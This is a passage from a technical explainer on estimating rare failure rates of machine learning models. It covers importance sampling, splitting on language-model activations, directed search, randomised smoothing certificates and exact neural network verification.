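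Two of their methods were forms of importance sampling that searched for inputs likely to produce the target token. Another, called *quadratic logit decomposition*, used the activations just before the model's final step. It split each activation into two uncorrelated parts, treated the parts as independent, and combined every example of one part with every example of the other. This turned 65,536 real activations into about 4.3 billion artificial ones, and the method counted how many would produce the target token.

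The same reasoning lets someone who has never seen a double six estimate its chance by multiplying each die's chance of a six. This gives the wrong answer if the dice are linked. For example, if they could never show the same number, the true chance would be zero instead of 1 in 36. Uncorrelated parts of an activation can still depend on each other in ways that make the estimate wrong.

Importance sampling was more accurate in the 2024 tests, but ARC points out that it can't work when failing inputs exist and nobody can find them. For example, SHA-256 turns any input into a 256-bit code, and finding an input that gives a particular code is practically impossible. If we treat the codes as random, we can still easily estimate the probability of getting that code, which is 1/2²⁵⁶, or about 10⁻⁷⁷.

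In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (July 2026), Parulekar and Liu apply splitting to activations on the same test. Their method fits a probability distribution to the activations and draws samples from it. The levels depend on how far the target token's score is below the highest score. At each level, the method drops the samples farthest from producing the token, copies the others, and moves the copies at random while keeping them plausible under the fitted distribution.

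For the rarest tokens, the methods that searched for inputs that produce them often found none and returned an estimate of zero. Quadratic logit decomposition avoided zeros but tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens. The new method's estimates were closer to the truth on average but varied more from token to token. Which of the two performed better depended on how heavily the comparison penalised underestimates. A tester who mainly worries about missing a catastrophe might prefer quadratic logit decomposition because it tends to overestimate.

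Parulekar and Liu also criticise the 2024 study for handling estimates of zero by adjusting each method's results using the true probabilities, which a tester wouldn't know in practice. Their own comparison is limited too, because it estimates the true probabilities from about 4.3 billion random inputs. A token with a probability of one in a billion should appear only about four times in that sample, which makes its measured probability uncertain by about 48%.

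Both studies used models with one to four layers, far smaller than the models people use, and inputs with independent tokens. The new method can also count activations that no actual input would produce. Parulekar and Liu therefore describe their estimates as diagnostic evidence, not a safety certificate.

Even a perfect estimate would apply only to the chosen input distribution, so it wouldn't limit the changed-use risk.

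### Directed search

A *directed search* changes an input step by step to bring the model closer to failing. AutoAttack does this for images, and red-teaming programs do it for prompts. In the experiment with concentric spheres, a search quickly found errors that 10 million random tests had missed.

Finding a failure by search proves that the failure set isn't empty, but it gives no information about the failure rate. Ray and Thakkar give the example of an aircraft warning system. Testing might find a combination of altitude, descent rate and terrain for which the warning sounds too late, but the certification authority also needs to know how often such conditions occur across the fleet.

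How much a tester can learn from an unsuccessful search depends on how likely the search was to find a failure if one existed. Suppose a tester thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has a certain kind of failure. If the search would find such a failure 90% of the time, finding nothing lowers that probability to 9%. It falls only to 47% if the search would find the failure 10% of the time.

Evaluators can measure a search's success rate by planting failures in copies of the model and counting how many the search finds. If it finds all of 30 planted failures, its miss rate is below 10% with 95% confidence, by the rule of three. But this bound applies only to failures like the planted ones. Jones and colleagues note that a search can also miss failures because it tries the wrong kind of input or gets stuck before reaching the worst input.

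Most searches depend on a signal that shows whether they are getting closer to a failure. For the earlier three-token trigger, with a vocabulary of 100,000, a search could find the tokens one at a time in at most 300,000 tries if each correct token visibly increased the model's tendency to fail. If the model behaves normally until all three are in place, the search has to try up to 10¹⁵ combinations. The image defences that disrupted gradients created a similar problem.

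Forecasts can help testers decide where to search. Jones and colleagues used their tail forecasts to predict whether a cheap or an expensive model would produce the more effective attack prompt for the same cost. The predictions were right 63% of the time, while always choosing the model that was better more often would have been right 54% of the time. When the two results differed by more than a factor of 100, the predictions were right 79% of the time.

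### Randomised smoothing

A certificate can show that there are no failures near an input, which a search can't do. *Randomised smoothing* changes the model so that a certificate can be produced from noisy copies of the input. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) explains that the method adds random noise to an input, runs an ordinary classifier on the result, and bases its answer on many such runs. In the usual version, the *smoothed classifier* returns the label that the ordinary classifier gives most often when independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ is added to every colour value of the picture.

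*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) shows how far an attacker can move the picture without changing the smoothed label. Suppose the ordinary classifier labels a share p of the noisy copies "cat", and the attacker moves the picture a distance d.

1. The move shifts the cloud of noisy copies, but the ordinary classifier still gives every point the same label as before. The share of cats falls only because the cloud now covers different points.
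2. For a given p, the share of cats falls most if the other labels lie where the move increases the cloud's density by the largest factor. With Gaussian noise, this factor grows steadily in the direction of the move. In the worst case, therefore, the other labels fill everything beyond a flat boundary at right angles to the move.
3. The region beyond that boundary contained a share 1 − p of the original cloud, so the boundary is at a distance of σ · z(1 − p) from the picture. As before, z(q) is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability q.
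4. "Cat" remains the most common label as long as the shifted picture is on the near side of the boundary, since more than half of the cloud is then on that side too.

The label therefore can't change within

safe radius = σ · z(1 − p)

With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.999, z(0.001) is 3.09 and the radius is about 1.5. In a CIFAR-10 image, this radius covers every change of up to 7/255 per colour value.

Ford and colleagues, discussed earlier, used the same formula to predict the distance to the nearest failure of an ordinary classifier with a flat boundary. Here the boundary can have any shape, because a flat one is the worst case. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* also proves that no larger radius can be guaranteed if all we know about the ordinary classifier is how often it gives each label.

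The tester has to estimate p from a limited number of noisy copies. If the model labels them all "cat", the rule of three gives a lower limit on p with 95% confidence. The table shows the resulting radius for σ = 0.5.

| Noisy copies, all labelled "cat" | Lower limit on p | Safe radius |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 0.999 | 1.5 |
| 10,000 | 0.9997 | 1.7 |
| 100,000 | 0.99997 | 2.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.999997 | 2.3 |

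The guarantee applies only to the smoothed classifier, so a developer who certifies that one but releases the ordinary classifier has no guarantee. The ordinary classifier may still mislabel one noisy copy in a thousand, and one of its failures could be right next to the original picture. The smoothed classifier is also slower, because each answer requires many runs. The certificate shows only that the label stays the same, so if the smoothed classifier labels a truck as a cat, it will do so throughout the safe radius.

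*Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) points out that the guarantee depends closely on how consistently the ordinary classifier labels noisy copies of an input. Noise with σ = 0.5 is very heavy, since the full range from black to white is only 1. If 80% of the noisy copies get the label "cat", the radius falls to 0.42, and if half or fewer do, this formula gives no guarantee.

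The number of dimensions also matters. With 150,528 values instead of 3,072, the same Euclidean radius of 1.5 allows a change of only about 1/255 per value if all values change equally.

### Exact verification

A *verifier* analyzes the network itself. The tester specifies a set of inputs and a condition on the outputs. For example, the set could be every picture whose pixel values are all within 2/255 of a given picture's, and the condition could be that "cat" gets the highest score. The verifier then tries to prove that the condition holds for the whole set or to find an input that violates it.

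Verifying a ReLU network is difficult because each unit that is active on some inputs in the set and inactive on others may force the verifier to consider two cases separately. Twenty such units can produce as many as about a million combinations, and a hundred can produce as many as about 10³⁰. Verifiers can rule out many combinations at once by calculating limits on the scores, but larger networks and larger sets of inputs generally leave more cases to check.

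An annual competition compares the leading verifiers. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams took part, with 16 regular and 9 extended sets of problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the aim as comparing the tools' scalability and speed. In both years, the organisers used standard file formats for the networks and for the conditions to prove, so the tools handle questions that can be stated as exact conditions on a particular network's inputs and outputs.

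"The model never gives harmful advice" isn't a condition of this kind. ARC suggests that a second model could make such a condition precise. For example, a program could count as buggy if GPT-4 answers yes when asked whether it contains bugs. But a verifier would then have to analyse the second model as well as the first, for every answer the first could give. The proof would also show only that the second model wouldn't flag any of those answers.

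For ordinary programs, testers can combine proof with sampling. Ray and Thakkar describe a safety monitor that takes a whole number as input, usually a small one. A solver proves that the monitor behaves correctly on every input below 50, which covers 99.43% of use. The tester then samples only from the remaining 0.57%. If n draws produce no failure, the rule of three puts the failure rate in that remainder at no more than 3/n, so the overall failure rate is at most 0.0057 × 3/n. Certifying an overall rate of one in a billion therefore takes about 17 million draws, compared with 3 billion for sampling alone.

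Ray and Thakkar's tool chooses between proving and sampling as it runs. On 126 benchmark programs, it determined the failure rate exactly for 59, compared with 51 for a version that relied on proofs alone. But the approach requires knowing what share of inputs in real use fall in the unproved region and being able to sample from that region. This is feasible for whole numbers with a known distribution, but much harder for photographs or prompts.

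A tester can also estimate adversarial risk by combining a random sample with verification and search. Suppose the tester draws 10,000 pictures at random, and for 6,000 of them a verifier proves that the model correctly labels every picture within a distance of 8/255. For another 3,000, either the model mislabels the original picture or a search finds a failure within that distance. The remaining 1,000 are undecided. The adversarial risk must then be between 30% and 40%, apart from a sampling error of about one percentage point. Better searches can raise the lower limit and better verifiers can reduce the upper one, but drawing more pictures would reduce only the sampling error.
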